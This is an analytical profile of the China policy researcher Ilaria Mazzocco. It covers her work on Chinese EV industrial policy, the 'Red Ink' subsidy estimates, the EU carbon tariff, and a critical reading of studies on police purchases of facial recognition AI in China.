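# Ilaria Mazzocco: career and research on China's industrial policy

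## Training and career, from Johns Hopkins to CSIS

Ilaria Mazzocco researches China's industrial policy, meaning state action that shifts resources towards chosen firms or sectors to reach a policy goal. Most of her work concerns electric vehicles (EVs), clean energy and climate policy. She works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington, where she is a senior fellow and the deputy director of its China economy programme, the Trustee Chair in Chinese Business and Economics. Earlier she led research on Chinese climate and energy policy at MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. According to her CSIS staff biography, she has more than a decade of experience in the field and speaks Chinese and Italian.

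### Education and early posts

Mazzocco is from Italy and took her bachelor's degree at Bard College in New York. She told the podcast host Kaiser Kuo (2024), in *China's EV Explosion, with Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS*, that she chose Chinese because she wanted to learn a language unrelated to the European ones. She also spent a year in Kunming, in south-west China. After her first trips there, she studied Central and Eastern Europe for a while, which probably explains her master's degree from Central European University. She said in CSIS's *Ilaria Mazzocco*, an interview from autumn 2021, that she then returned to graduate school to study Chinese politics because she thought the subject crucial to understanding many global problems.

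Mazzocco earned a second master's degree and a PhD at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). USCC's *Ilaria Mazzocco*, an August 2023 biography for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, lists the same degrees. None of her published biographies mentions a degree in economics, and her doctoral research compared cities, drawing on fieldwork and conversations. This background is relevant when she writes about statistical studies.

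She also worked as a research assistant for the China Africa Research Initiative and the China Environment Forum at the Wilson Center in Washington. Wilson Center's *Ilaria Mazzocco* gives no dates for either post but places both before her job at MacroPolo. During graduate school she interned for a summer at a Chinese environmental NGO. China was then building up its environmental and climate regulation, which she called "a real-time laboratory for understanding institutional change".

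Mazzocco came to EVs later, and partly by accident. She began her PhD around 2015 with an interest in climate policy and local governments. When she went to China for fieldwork in 2017, she told Kuo, nobody wanted to discuss the vague topics she had in mind and "everybody just wanted to talk about electric vehicles". She advises doctoral students to choose a subject people are willing to talk about. The advice is sensible, but it means that her choice of case depended partly on access, and people may talk more freely about a booming industry than about a failing one.

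Mazzocco's dissertation compared EV policy in three cities from 2010 to 2019 and found that their strategies varied with local priorities and existing ties to industry. Her biographies do not give the year of her degree, but the dissertation's coverage through 2019 and her published work at MacroPolo by July 2020 suggest that she finished in 2019 or 2020.

### Industrial policy and local governments

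A government that pursues industrial policy picks a sector, such as solar panels or EVs, and steers money, customers or legal advantages towards it, rather than leaving investors alone to decide which industries grow. In CSIS's *Big Data China*, the Trustee Chair describes the purpose of China's industrial policy as making Chinese companies and sectors more competitive against foreign ones.

The state can do this by paying for research, lending to factories, refunding part of the price to buyers, buying the product for its own fleets, taxing imports, or requiring manufacturers to produce a certain share of the favoured goods. Other countries use these tools too. In 2010 the US government lent Tesla $465 million for a plant in California, and Tesla repaid the loan with interest three years later. Often the conditions matter more than the payment. Norway subsidised EVs but imported all of them,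 so the subsidies helped drivers and the climate but no Norwegian carmaker. China never subsidised imported cars. It also required a domestic manufacturer to own the core intellectual property for one of three EV drivetrain technologies, as Mazzocco explained in MacroPolo's *Electrifying* (2020), a case study of the industry's first decade.

China's central government sets goals and general rules, while local governments (provincial, city and lower) carry out much of the policy, often with their own money and with their own firms' interests in mind. EV subsidies worked this way. In 2009 four central agencies began a pilot programme that subsidised electric buses, taxis and other public vehicles in selected cities. In 2010 the central government extended the subsidies to private buyers in six cities and let local governments add more. Shenzhen, the home of the carmaker BYD, added so much that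 in 2014 a resident could buy BYD's e6 for about a third less than its factory price of 369,800 yuan (some $53,000). Hangzhou backed low-cost car-sharing fleets instead of private buyers.

Cities have good reason to prefer local carmakers, which employ their residents and pay them taxes. Several cities wrote technical standards and other conditions that kept carmakers from elsewhere in China out of their subsidy programs and procurement contracts. This protection gave young firms a first market, but it also fragmented the national market, and some brands never sold much outside their home region.

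Researchers still disagree about how much credit Beijing can take for the EV boom. Pekingnology's *How Local China Built the EV Boom* discusses a 2026 article in *The China Journal* in which Fengming Lu and Xiao Ma attribute the boom to alliances between local governments and private capital, which reshaped the car industry from below. Mazzocco also sees cities as leading in the early years, but she gives the central government a larger role from 2016 onwards.

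### MacroPolo

Mazzocco wrote that case study at MacroPolo, the Chicago think tank of the Paulson Institute. The institute announced MacroPolo as a digital platform on China's economy in a letter dated 29 June 2017, available as WWSG's *Introducing MacroPolo* (2017). Damien Ma, a former analyst at the political risk firm Eurasia Group, founded it and was still managing director in October 2024, according to MacroPolo's *Damien Ma* (2024). MacroPolo covered political economy, energy and technology, including artificial intelligence. Mazzocco worked on energy as a senior research associate. DigiChina's *Ilaria Mazzocco*, a Stanford listing from those years, describes her focus as China's energy and climate policy and their overlap with industrial policy.

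*Electrifying* appeared on 8 July 2020. MacroPolo's web version has no byline, but Mazzocco (2023) cited it as her own in *Ilaria Mazzocco Testimony*. It is about how China's EV sales grew from 5,000 in 2011 to more than a million in 2019. Her explanation begins with city governments, which bought electric buses and taxis before many households would consider an EV. This gave manufacturers steady orders while the technology was still poor. BYD, a battery maker that had entered the car business in 2003 by buying an ailing state-owned firm, designed the e6 for the taxi market. By 2018, an estimated 18% of China's buses were electric.

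The second half of the case study covers what went wrong. MacroPolo estimated total government spending on the industry between 2009 and 2017 at $60 billion, including almost $37 billion in consumer subsidies. By that estimate, the consumer subsidies equaled about a quarter of the value of all EV sales in the period. By some counts, more than 400 EV firms had registered by 2018, but only about 60 were making cars. A 2016 government investigation found that some manufacturers had claimed subsidies for vehicles that did not exist, or had sold cars to related companies to collect the money. Mazzocco noted that these revelations came just as Beijing was rethinking its approach. She inferred from the timing that blaming local governments made it easier to tighten central control, but left open whether anyone had planned it.

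Beijing then cut the subsidies. From 2017 it capped local payments at half the national level, and in June 2019 it ended them for passenger cars. The "dual credit" policy, which borrows from a Californian scheme, replaced them. Each carmaker, Chinese or foreign, has to earn EV credits equal to a set percentage of its total production, 12% in 2020 and 18% by 2023. Fully electric cars earn more credits than hybrids. A firm that made 100,000 cars in 2020 would have needed 12,000 credits, which it could have earned with 4,000 battery cars at, say, three credits each. A firm that falls short must buy credits from one with a surplus. The policy moves the cost of promoting EVs from public budgets to carmakers, and city officials no longer decide who receives the money.

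Mazzocco concluded from this that Chinese industrial policy is messier and more adaptable than either its admirers or its critics tend to assume. Beijing could abandon a tool that had stopped working, and in this case did so faster than she had expected. She qualified this by noting that a glut of credits had pushed their price very low, that the government had extended some national subsidies when car sales fell in 2020, and that Anhui province had just arranged a $1 billion investment in the struggling start-up NIO in return for the company moving its headquarters to Hefei. The NIO deal is hard to reconcile with the idea of a retreat from local support. Her forecast that weaker firms would drop out also looks early, since Pekingnology reported in 2026 that some observers still saw the industry as a story of overcapacity and brutal price wars.

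Mazzocco also wrote a shorter article for MacroPolo, *Inflection Point*, about the government's EV plan for 2021 to 2035, which came out soon after Xi Jinping promised that China would reach carbon neutrality by 2060. She found that, compared with the previous plan from 2012, the new one expected consumers rather than the government to drive sales, and shifted the technical priority from motors and drivetrains to software and connectivity. The Chinese term for "smart" appears 39 times in the new plan and "operating system" ten times, while the old one barely used either. These word counts are decent evidence of what officials wanted in 2020, but they don't show whether ministries and cities followed the plan. Her dissertation gives reason to doubt that they would follow it uniformly.

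According to an undated notice on its archived site, MacroPolo ceased operations after eight years because the Paulson Institute would direct its independent research to supporting its own programmes. MacroPolo launched in 2017 and Ma was still in post in October 2024, so it probably closed in late 2024 or in 2025, several years after Mazzocco had left.

### CSIS and the Trustee Chair

Mazzocco joined CSIS as a fellow in autumn 2021. Her first publications there continued her climate work. On 24 September, the Trustee Chair released her short analysis of China's commitment to stop financing new coal plants abroad. In November, she took part in a discussion on ChinaFile, an online magazine, about when China would give up coal. She was a senior fellow by August 2023, when she first appeared before the US-China Commission.

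CSIS does not give a date for her promotion to deputy director, but it was most likely in autumn 2024. OECD's *Ilaria Mazzocco*, a speaker's entry for a conference session on 11 October 2024, lists her only as senior fellow. Kuo introduced her as deputy director and senior fellow on 12 December 2024. The October listing is weaker evidence because conference organisers often shorten titles or reuse old ones.

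The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, has a page for Mazzocco, probably because she was a guest speaker or an outside contributor. The page, *Ilaria Mazzocco*, includes a standard notice offering MERICS experts for comment to the press, which could be mistaken for a sign that she worked there. However, it gives only her CSIS title, and none of her biographies mentions a post in Berlin.

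The Trustee Chair is both a programme and the title of the person who leads it, Scott Kennedy. He is a political scientist with a doctorate from George Washington University and, like Mazzocco, a master's degree from SAIS. He taught at Indiana University for more than 14 years and wrote *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005). According to *Scott Kennedy*, a biography from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, he has interviewed thousands of officials, executives, lawyers and scholars over almost 30 years of travel to China. He was previously deputy director of another CSIS programme, the Freeman Chair in China Studies, and director of a project on Chinese business, according to The Cipher Brief's *Scott Kennedy*. In 2023, Mazzocco cited his study of the EV industry, *China's Risky Drive into New-Energy Vehicles*, alongside her own.

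CSIS's *Experts and Staff* lists four people in the programme: Kennedy, Mazzocco, associate fellow Ryan Featherston and programme manager Isabella McCallum. It also lists eight non-resident affiliates. The team studies China's economy, companies, banks, trade and clean technology. With Stanford researchers, it runs Big Data China, which explains academic data studies to policymakers. The programme writes for readers in Washington. CSIS's *Chinese Business and Economics* commits it to proposing policies for the United States and others, so its reports usually end with recommendations, whereas a university study of the same subject might not.

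CSIS names no funder for the programme as a whole. *China's EV Industry*, part of its EV project, acknowledges only "generous support to CSIS". *The Global EV Shift*, an October 2025 report by Mazzocco and Featherston on EVs in emerging economies, thanks the Drive Electric Campaign, a philanthropic effort to speed the switch to electric transport. The campaign therefore has a stake in how governments see EVs. That is relevant when the report presents EV adoption as a way to cut oil imports, though it is not evidence that the campaign shaped the findings.

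Her research has widened since her dissertation. She told Kuo that EVs were "not a hot topic at all" when she chose them, and that she could not have predicted how much they would come to matter in China's foreign relations. Much of her recent work is about those relations. In September 2024 she published a brief with Ryan C. Berg and Rubi Bledsoe on EVs and China's economic ties with Latin America. In April 2026 she wrote with Kate Koren, Kennedy and Philip Luck about export controls, which governments use to limit sales of certain goods or technology abroad. That June, she and Ray Cai published a report on China's response to the European Union's charge on carbon-intensive imports.

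## Fieldwork and spending estimates on Chinese industrial policy

### Three cities

In her dissertation, Mazzocco found that three Chinese cities promoted EVs in different ways, depending on local priorities and existing ties to industry. She did not name the cities when she described the research to CSIS. Her MacroPolo case study discusses Shenzhen and Hangzhou, which may not be among the three.

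City governments' ties to carmakers are older than the EV industry. In the article that Pekingnology excerpted, Lu and Ma write that Beijing once tried to concentrate car production in a few large state-owned companies. It reserved tax deductions, low-interest loans and easier access to foreign currency for state-owned firms that could build more than 300,000 vehicles a year. The policy formally shut most cities out of large-scale car manufacturing. But many cities still had small vehicle makers left over from the Mao years, and scarce supply and high import tariffs gave local governments a reason to build up their car industries. So when EV subsidies began in 2009, some city governments already had a carmaker to support.

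Comparing cities within one country is a good way to study this, because national policy alone cannot explain why they differ. The three strategies should have been much more alike if the cities had simply carried out Beijing's orders. Fieldwork also let Mazzocco follow decisions as officials revised them. She told CSIS that anyone who reads a policy statement and then looks at the results ten years later can easily imagine a clear plan and miss the compromises and changes of goal in between.

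Three cases cannot show how common each strategy was across China. They also make it hard to separate the effect of industrial ties from that of a city's wealth or size, because there are more possible causes than cities. A later study, *Mission-oriented innovation, state capacities, and local experimentation* (Gomes, 2025), adds Shandong and Guangxi, where local governments experimented with EVs. It draws on policy documents, news reports, industry data and interviews. Cities whose experiments failed, or that never experimented, would be more useful additions.

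### What "Red Ink" counts

Fieldwork in cities gives little indication of how much China spends on industrial policy as a whole. Mazzocco estimated that spending at CSIS with Scott Kennedy and Gerard DiPippo, then a senior fellow in its economics programme. *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022) estimates that the total for 2019 was at least 1.73% of GDP, or $248 billion at market exchange rates and $407 billion at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in China. The three chose 2019 because the pandemic distorted spending in 2020. The same method gave 1.89% for 2017 and 1.79% for 2018.

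Their definition of industrial policy covers both open support, such as a cash grant to a chipmaker, and implicit support, such as a cheap loan from a state bank. It excludes roads, schools and general help for small businesses because these do not favour a particular industry. The authors also left out farm subsidies and regional development programmes.

A second group of tools fits the definition, but the authors had no reliable way to estimate its cost. It includes protective tariffs, rules that require foreign firms to produce locally, informal guidance from officials, and government procurement, which they thought might be the largest omission. *Big Spender* (Chen, 2022), an article for the news magazine The Wire China, reported that government departments accounted for more than 40% of China's EV sales between 2009 and 2017. Only the amount paid above the market price would count as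 a subsidy, however, and governments rarely publish enough detail to calculate it.

China's government reports its subsidy programmes to the World Trade Organization (WTO) without saying what they cost, so the authors began with the accounts of companies listed on stock markets, which disclose the subsidies they receive. For state-owned firms, they took the ratio of subsidies to sales at the listed ones and applied it to the sales of all of them, which gave 304 billion yuan. China publishes no total for private firms' sales, so they added only the subsidies that listed private firms had reported. This brought the sum to 437 billion yuan, or $63 billion. They then subtracted about $9 billion in government research funding, which they counted separately. This item excludes unlisted private companies, which include many start-ups.

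By the end of 2020 Chinese governments had set up 1,851 state investment funds, known as "guidance funds", which buy shares in companies in favoured sectors. The funds had raised 5.65 trillion yuan ($820 billion). The authors assumed that such funds pay 10% more for shares than a private investor would, and counted only that 10% as a subsidy. They used the same rate for every economy. The 10% figure is little more than a guess, but doubling it would add only 0.07% of GDP to China's estimated total.

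The table gives the results for China, South Korea and the United States.

| Tool | China, $ billion | China, % of GDP | South Korea, % of GDP | United States, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct subsidies | 53.9 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Tax breaks for research | 10.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Government funding of business research | 9.4 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Other tax breaks | 54.7 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
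| Below-market credit | 73.6 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| State investment funds | 10.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Tools counted only for China | 36.0 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Total | 247.7 | 1.73 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Cheap land, worth 0.21% of GDP, makes up most of the "tools counted only for China". Local governments control land-use rights and sell some of them to firms below the market price. The rest is the benefit to state-owned firms of paying suppliers late, plus a scheme that lets banks swap loans for shares. The swaps are worth 4.5 billion yuan, or about $650 million, which the report misprints as $650 billion.

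The authors dropped these items when they compared China with other economies, which lowers China's figure to 1.48% of GDP. This is still more than twice South Korea's 0.67%. France follows with 0.55%, Japan with 0.50%, Germany and Taiwan with 0.41% each, the United States with 0.39% and Brazil with 0.33%. China's lead comes from subsidies, credit and tax breaks other than those for research. It spends a smaller share of GDP on research support than South Korea or the United States.

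### Cheap credit and the objections to it

Credit is the largest item and the easiest to dispute. For most of the other economies, the authors took the loans that development banks and export credit agencies had made to firms and multiplied them by the gap between interest rates on risky and safe corporate bonds, which was 2.25 percentage points in the United States. This method would not work for China. Its main development bank lends mostly for infrastructure, and most lending to industry comes from commercial banks, nearly all of them state-owned in a broad sense. Nobody publishes how much of that lending serves a policy goal.

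DiPippo and colleagues measured how much more cheaply state-owned firms borrow than private ones. Following the analyst Thomas Gatley, they put the advantage at 1.4 percentage points on bonds and 0.5 points on bank loans, and applied these rates to all the debt of state-owned firms. A state-owned firm with 10 billion yuan in loans and 1 billion yuan in bonds would save 50 million yuan a year on the loans and 14 million on the bonds. Across the economy, the saving came to 509 billion yuan, including a small addition for export loans.

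The estimate of state firms' borrowing advantage depends on who owns a firm rather than what it makes. It includes a cheap loan to a state-owned toll-road company but leaves out one that a private battery maker gets because the mayor asked the bank for it. The authors conceded that the borrowing advantage is not industrial policy in a narrow sense, but argued that keeping a large state sector is one of Beijing's goals. That is a fair reading of Chinese policy, though it stretches the idea of favouring particular industries.

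China still ranks clearly first when credit is excluded, but no longer by a factor of two. Its comparable figure falls from 1.48% to 0.96% of GDP, and South Korea's from 0.67% to 0.55%. In dollars, China would have spent about $138 billion and the United States $84 billion.

The US State Department funded the study, and its first chapter treats China's "state capitalist system" as a problem for American foreign economic policy. Those are good reasons to check whether its assumptions inflate China's figure, but most of them lower it. The authors gave unlisted private firms a value of zero and used a credit estimate about half the size of a similar estimate from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). For the other economies, they generally counted the whole amount when they could not separate industrial policy from other support.

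Kennedy (2025) recorded Western and Chinese criticisms of the estimates in *The Resurgence and Proliferation of Industrial Policy*, a set of conference slides. Some Western critics wanted him to include procurement and officials' oral guidance, or objected to comparing a non-market system with individual policies in market economies. Chinese critics said the work over-counts cheap credit and procurement in China and under-counts American support, including state-level spending, anti-dumping tariffs and the large industrial laws of 2022. The point about credit is the strongest of these Chinese criticisms. "Red Ink" did not count procurement for any economy, and it did include American state and local subsidies. The 2022 laws could not have affected spending in 2019, though they would matter a good deal for a newer comparison.

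### From 1.73% to 4.9%

In September 2022, four months after "Red Ink", Kennedy gave The Wire China a much higher figure of 4.9% of GDP, or about $700 billion a year. A footnote in The Wire China dates the data to 2019, when Chinese GDP was about $14.3 trillion, so the additional 3.2% or so of GDP, some $450 billion, came from changed assumptions rather than new spending. According to Chen, most of the increase came from new estimates for financial tools (guidance funds, cheap credit for state-owned firms and tolerance of their late payments), and Kennedy also added procurement.

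The spending estimate in "Red Ink" (2022) would be higher under different assumptions. State-owned firms owed their suppliers a net 7 trillion yuan or more. "Red Ink" valued the benefit of this credit at 38 billion yuan a year by applying only the half-point advantage that state-owned firms have on loans. Applying the full bank lending rate gives 430 billion yuan, which adds 0.4% of GDP to the estimate. Using the IMF's older credit estimate adds about 0.5%. Counting all of the guidance funds' yearly investment as a subsidy, instead of a tenth of it, adds about 0.6%, but this is an extreme assumption because the state gets shares for its money.

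Together these changes bring the total to about 3.3%. This rough reconstruction, which is not Kennedy's own calculation, suggests that reaching 4.9% requires generous assumptions about finance, a large value for procurement, or both. Chen also wrote that the new figure was about 12 times that of the United States. That ratio fits the American figure in "Red Ink" as a share of GDP, but in dollars it is closer to eight. The comparison also seems to use a broad count for China and a narrow one for the United States.

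*Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 working paper by IMF economists, puts the cost at about 4% of GDP a year, counting cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land. This falls between the two earlier estimates, nearer the higher one. It excludes procurement, so it does not confirm Kennedy's figure item by item, but it suggests that 1.73% is a lower limit, as its authors said.

These figures are all out of date. The research organisation RAND found that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since peaking around 2022, as local budgets tightened. The state now relies more on guidance funds, targeted credit and purchasing mandates, which "Red Ink" found hardest to price. An updated version might therefore show lower spending even if the state's influence over industry had grown.

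"Red Ink" (2022) takes no position on how governments should use its estimates, but it does foresee a role for them in trade disputes. The public record of an Australian anti-dumping case now includes a copy of the study and a press report about it, *China spends far more than others to help favoured industries* (2025), in which Kennedy calls China "a large outlier". Anti-dumping officials investigate whether foreign companies are exporting goods at unfairly low prices, and evidence of state support can help local producers argue that prices in the exporter's home market are unreliable. The filing does not mean that the investigators accepted this argument. A national total also cannot show how far subsidies lowered the price of one product, although the study's chapter on aluminium, semiconductors and EVs might be more useful for that.

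### EVs in emerging economies

*The Global EV Shift*, by Mazzocco and Featherston, examines how other governments respond when Chinese EVs arrive. It covers six countries, according to the podcast Shift Key, which interviewed Mazzocco about the study. Like her dissertation, it draws its evidence from comparing a few governments in a similar situation.

Chinese companies are driving much of the growth. In a short companion piece, *China Is Driving EV Adoption Rates in Emerging Economies*, Mazzocco and Featherston reported that Chinese-made cars accounted for about 85% of new EV sales in Brazil in 2024. In the first nine months of 2025, BYD alone had around 20% of the EV market in Turkey and 73% in Mexico. The Brazilian figure covers all EVs made in China, including any sold by foreign brands.

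Governments have their own reasons to welcome these cars. EVs can reduce spending on imported oil, which protects foreign currency reserves, and they create work in charging and digital services. Deciding whether to import them or try to make them is harder. In *The Electric Vehicle Playbook*, an online version of the research, Mazzocco and Featherston warn that free trade currently means more dependence on China, while industrial policy can easily fail and cost a great deal.

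Indonesia temporarily removed tariffs on imported EVs for carmakers that committed to building a factory in the country, as Thailand had done before it. Carmakers can start selling before their plants are ready, and the government gives up some tariff revenue in the hope of getting an industry. But the carmakers may not build the factories, and a factory that only assembles imported parts would leave the country almost as dependent on imports as before. Sales figures are not enough to judge whether the policy works, which will take several years of data on local production and where the batteries come from.

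China's path is difficult to copy. "Red Ink" noted that the country's huge home market lets it run policies at a scale that its East Asian neighbours could not match. Most emerging economies have far fewer car buyers, so they have less to offer a manufacturer in exchange for building a plant.

### Europe's carbon tariff and China's provinces

In June 2026, CSIS published *The New Carbon Order*, by Mazzocco and Ray Cai, who works on energy and climate there. The report examines how the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) affects institutions inside China. CBAM is a tariff on the emissions from making certain imports. European factories have to pay for their emissions under the EU's carbon market. Without a tariff, production could move to countries where emitting is free, and global emissions would not fall.

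The tariff covers cement, fertiliser, electricity, iron and steel, aluminium, and hydrogen. Each year, importers report the emissions from producing their goods and hand over one certificate per tonne of carbon dioxide. In the first quarter of 2026 a certificate cost €75.36. At the full rate, a tonne of steel that caused two tonnes of emissions would cost the importer about €151, less any carbon price the producer had already paid at home. The deduction gives other governments a reason to charge for carbon themselves, since otherwise the money goes to Europe.

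The six categories that the tariff now covers made up only 0.8% of China's exports to the EU in 2025, and nearly all of that was iron and steel. But the EU expects that from 2028 the tariff will also cover about 180 products made with a lot of steel or aluminium, including household appliances. In 2021 a Chinese government research centre modelled an extreme case in which the tariff covered every Chinese export. It found that GDP could fall by up to 0.64%, with 2.3 million manufacturing jobs at risk. Mazzocco and Cai consider such a wide expansion unlikely.

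Chinese officials publicly condemn the tariff as protectionist, but unlike Russia, China has not brought a WTO case against it. Chinese experts who spoke privately with the authors between 2024 and 2026 said the central government was letting local authorities and companies work out how to comply. The report does not identify these experts, so readers have to trust the authors' choice of whom to ask. Some public documents support part of this account by describing China's own carbon market as a way to respond to the tariff. That market covers about 60% of national emissions but still gives most permits away for free, so Chinese exporters have little to deduct from the tariff.

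The report's most original evidence is a count of local carbon accounting platforms, which are mostly government bureaus that help firms calculate each product's emissions and get the result certified. Mazzocco and Cai found that authorities had officially announced 30 at the provincial level. They list 11 as planned, 11 as pilots and seven as operating in April 2026, which leaves one unexplained. They also mention "other provinces" with only general plans. Mainland China has just 31 provincial-level units, which suggests that some have more than one platform. Neither problem changes the main point that fewer than a quarter of the platforms were operating.

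It is harder to say whether the tariff caused them. All the active bureaus opened after the EU adopted the tariff in 2023, and in fact after 2024, but the timing is also consistent with Chinese causes, since Beijing set its carbon neutrality goal in 2020 and plans to expand its carbon market in 2027. CSIS gives another reason for caution. Chinese aluminium producers have moved as much as 30% of the country's capacity to regions with plenty of clean power, but they began in 2017, two years before the EU first proposed the tariff. The evidence supports little more than Mazzocco and Cai's conclusion that the tariff has probably sped up work already under way, at least locally.

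Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Shanghai were among the first to set up platforms. All four are rich and have many exporters, and their governments have more money and staff to build them. Mazzocco similarly found in her dissertation that local conditions affect how a national policy turns out. Here too, the causes are hard to separate because they occur together. If the tariff was the main reason, even poor provinces that sell a lot of steel and aluminium to Europe should have moved early. The paper does not test this, but its list of platforms would be a good starting point.

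## Explaining other scholars' data, including on AI surveillance

### Big Data China

Mazzocco also writes about other scholars' evidence in her work for Big Data China, the Trustee Chair's joint project with the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. In CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* (2022), the transcript of a launch event, the Stanford centre's co-director Scott Rozelle said the aim was to make difficult academic papers understandable to policymakers, companies and the public. Kennedy said that Mazzocco led the work on each of the project's long articles, which it calls features.

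The feature launched that day has the same title. It combines Mazzocco's summary of other scholars' statistical research with her own policy advice. She noted in CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* that the scholars' papers make no specific policy recommendations, so strong evidence for their findings does not necessarily support her advice.

The Stanford centre paid for the feature, Rozelle introduced the two featured scholars as close friends, and the scholars supplied the data, so the feature is not an independent review of the research. But Mazzocco also got comments from two other specialists in Chinese technology, Paul Triolo and Matt Sheehan.

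### From unrest to police contracts

The feature covers two studies of facial recognition AI. It presents them mainly as the work of David Yang of Harvard and Noam Yuchtman of the London School of Economics. Martin Beraja of MIT is the first author of both, and Andrew Kao of Harvard co-wrote one. The scholars also used the word "symbiosis", in the subtitle of a draft of *AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021).

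They describe a loop in which local unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, which reduces later unrest. The companies that supply it gain access to police data, which helps them develop more software for the police and private customers.

To test this, the scholars collected 2,997,105 Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them with 7,837 facial recognition firms, of which 1,095 had won at least one contract. They took 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the first study, counts protests, public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott, as unrest. Protests make up only about a quarter of the average unrest it reports. In her summary, Mazzocco often writes "protests" where the data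 cover all three.

China's censors could also distort the count. The authors replied that censors generally allow reports of local unrest, that a count based on Radio Free Asia gave similar levels, and that the results were similar for all three types of event, which differ in sensitivity.

They found that police in a prefecture, a city-level unit, bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. An increase of about 18 incidents (one standard deviation) was associated with roughly 0.7 more police contracts (0.2 standard deviations). Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

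Something else could still cause both the unrest and the purchases of police technology. A fast-growing city, for example, might have more disputes and also more money for such technology. The authors controlled for local GDP, population and government revenue, and used the weather as a further check. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, but it gives the police no reason to buy software. If purchases also follow the part of unrest that depends on the weather, the unrest is probably the cause.

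A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Weather alone predicted little, but it became useful when combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, when people were presumably more ready to protest. Weather can also affect police budgets, for instance by damaging the local economy, but controlling for income and government revenue made little difference.

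The weather method gave an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, almost twice the simpler estimate. But the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was only 0.24. The weather results are therefore good evidence that unrest leads to purchases, but weak evidence that the effect is larger than 0.2.

City and lower-level governments sign most of the contracts, so Mazzocco concluded that China's surveillance purchasing is less centralised than outsiders assume. Paul Mozur, who covered Chinese surveillance for *The New York Times*, partly disagreed at the launch. He had seen central police documents that specify what cameras should detect, and called the build-up "absolutely a national effort". He also said that some local forces use the technology well and others badly, and that a big protest may finally prompt a slow department to act. Both accounts can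 be true if Beijing sets the direction and local police decide when to buy, much as cities did with EV subsidies.

### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

Beraja and his co-authors asked if weather that usually brings unrest brings less of it where the police already have more facial recognition. A simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of unrest, because the police buy it where they have had unrest.

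Police AI does weaken the effect of the weather, but by less than Mazzocco reported. She wrote in her feature that an increase of one standard deviation in police AI purchases halved the effect. In the published paper, Beraja and colleagues put the reduction at a quarter, and found a reduction of half or more only where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. If the weather would normally bring eight extra incidents, the published estimate implies about six with more facial recognition, and four or fewer with more of both. Mazzocco was working from a November 2021 draft, so later revisions may explain the difference.

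Two other results support the authors' interpretation. Cameras without facial recognition had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The second result makes it less likely that the effect is due only to cities being well run or technologically advanced.

This evidence is still weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. The authors acknowledge that the police's earlier purchases, unlike the weather, are not random. The basic estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although it becomes firmer with more controls. Once the authors applied all their controls, places with more police AI did not have detectably less unrest in average weather. The technology may therefore help the police contain flare-ups without making unrest rarer in general, so Mazzocco's heading, "AI Tech Prevents Future Unrest", is too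 strong.

Mozur explained how prevention could work. Police load the faces of perhaps 300 people into software that alerts them when a camera spots one. The list may include thieves, people with mental illness, and petitioners, who travel to Beijing to complain to the central authorities. If a known petitioner appears near a railway station, officers can stop them.

An 80-year-old petitioner, Mr Jiang, told Mozur's team how he had reached Beijing. He switched off his phone, paid cash for private cars, got off a train before the stop on his ticket, and left a bus before the police could check his identity card. Since then, police have come to his house whenever his phone is off. His story is good evidence that surveillance makes petitioning harder, but he was mostly evading phone tracking and identity checks rather than facial recognition. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's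 death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), also treats these tools as a single system, which it says has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously.

Triolo, a technology consultant and Trustee Chair affiliate, asked at the launch how much AI adds to a police force that was already good at tracking people. He wondered whether the sight of cameras alone might deter protesters, and whether police databases were connected well enough for the software to work. The study's published result on cameras alone partly answers the question about deterrence. The study cannot settle the question about databases, because it measures what the police bought rather than how they used it.

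### What the suppliers gain

The second study is about the companies. To train facial recognition software, a firm needs many images of the same faces from different angles, and police cameras collect them. In 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The supplier can then use the data, or the software it trained on them, in a commercial product, such as a system that tracks shoppers around a store.

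Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, could not see how much data each firm received, so they estimated it from the number of cameras. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the prefecture had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median at the time, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. Any police contract may bring a firm money, a better reputation and political connections, so they compared firms that all had police contracts, hoping to isolate the effect of the data.

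Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released 1.9 more commercial products and 2.9 more government products than firms with data-scarce ones. Mazzocco gave almost the same numbers, two and three, but described them as gains over companies that had won no government contract, which overstates the importance of the data. Firms' commercial output rose by about 5.8 products in the three years after a data-scarce contract and by about 7.7 after a data-rich one. So even if the camera measure is sound, data explain only about a quarter of the increase at the data-rich firms. The rest came from other benefits of the contract or would have happened anyway.

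The feature also describes the increase as immediate. In the published results, the advantage of data-rich contracts after six months is too small to distinguish from chance. It is clearer after a year, then weakens, and is clearest at the end of the three years.

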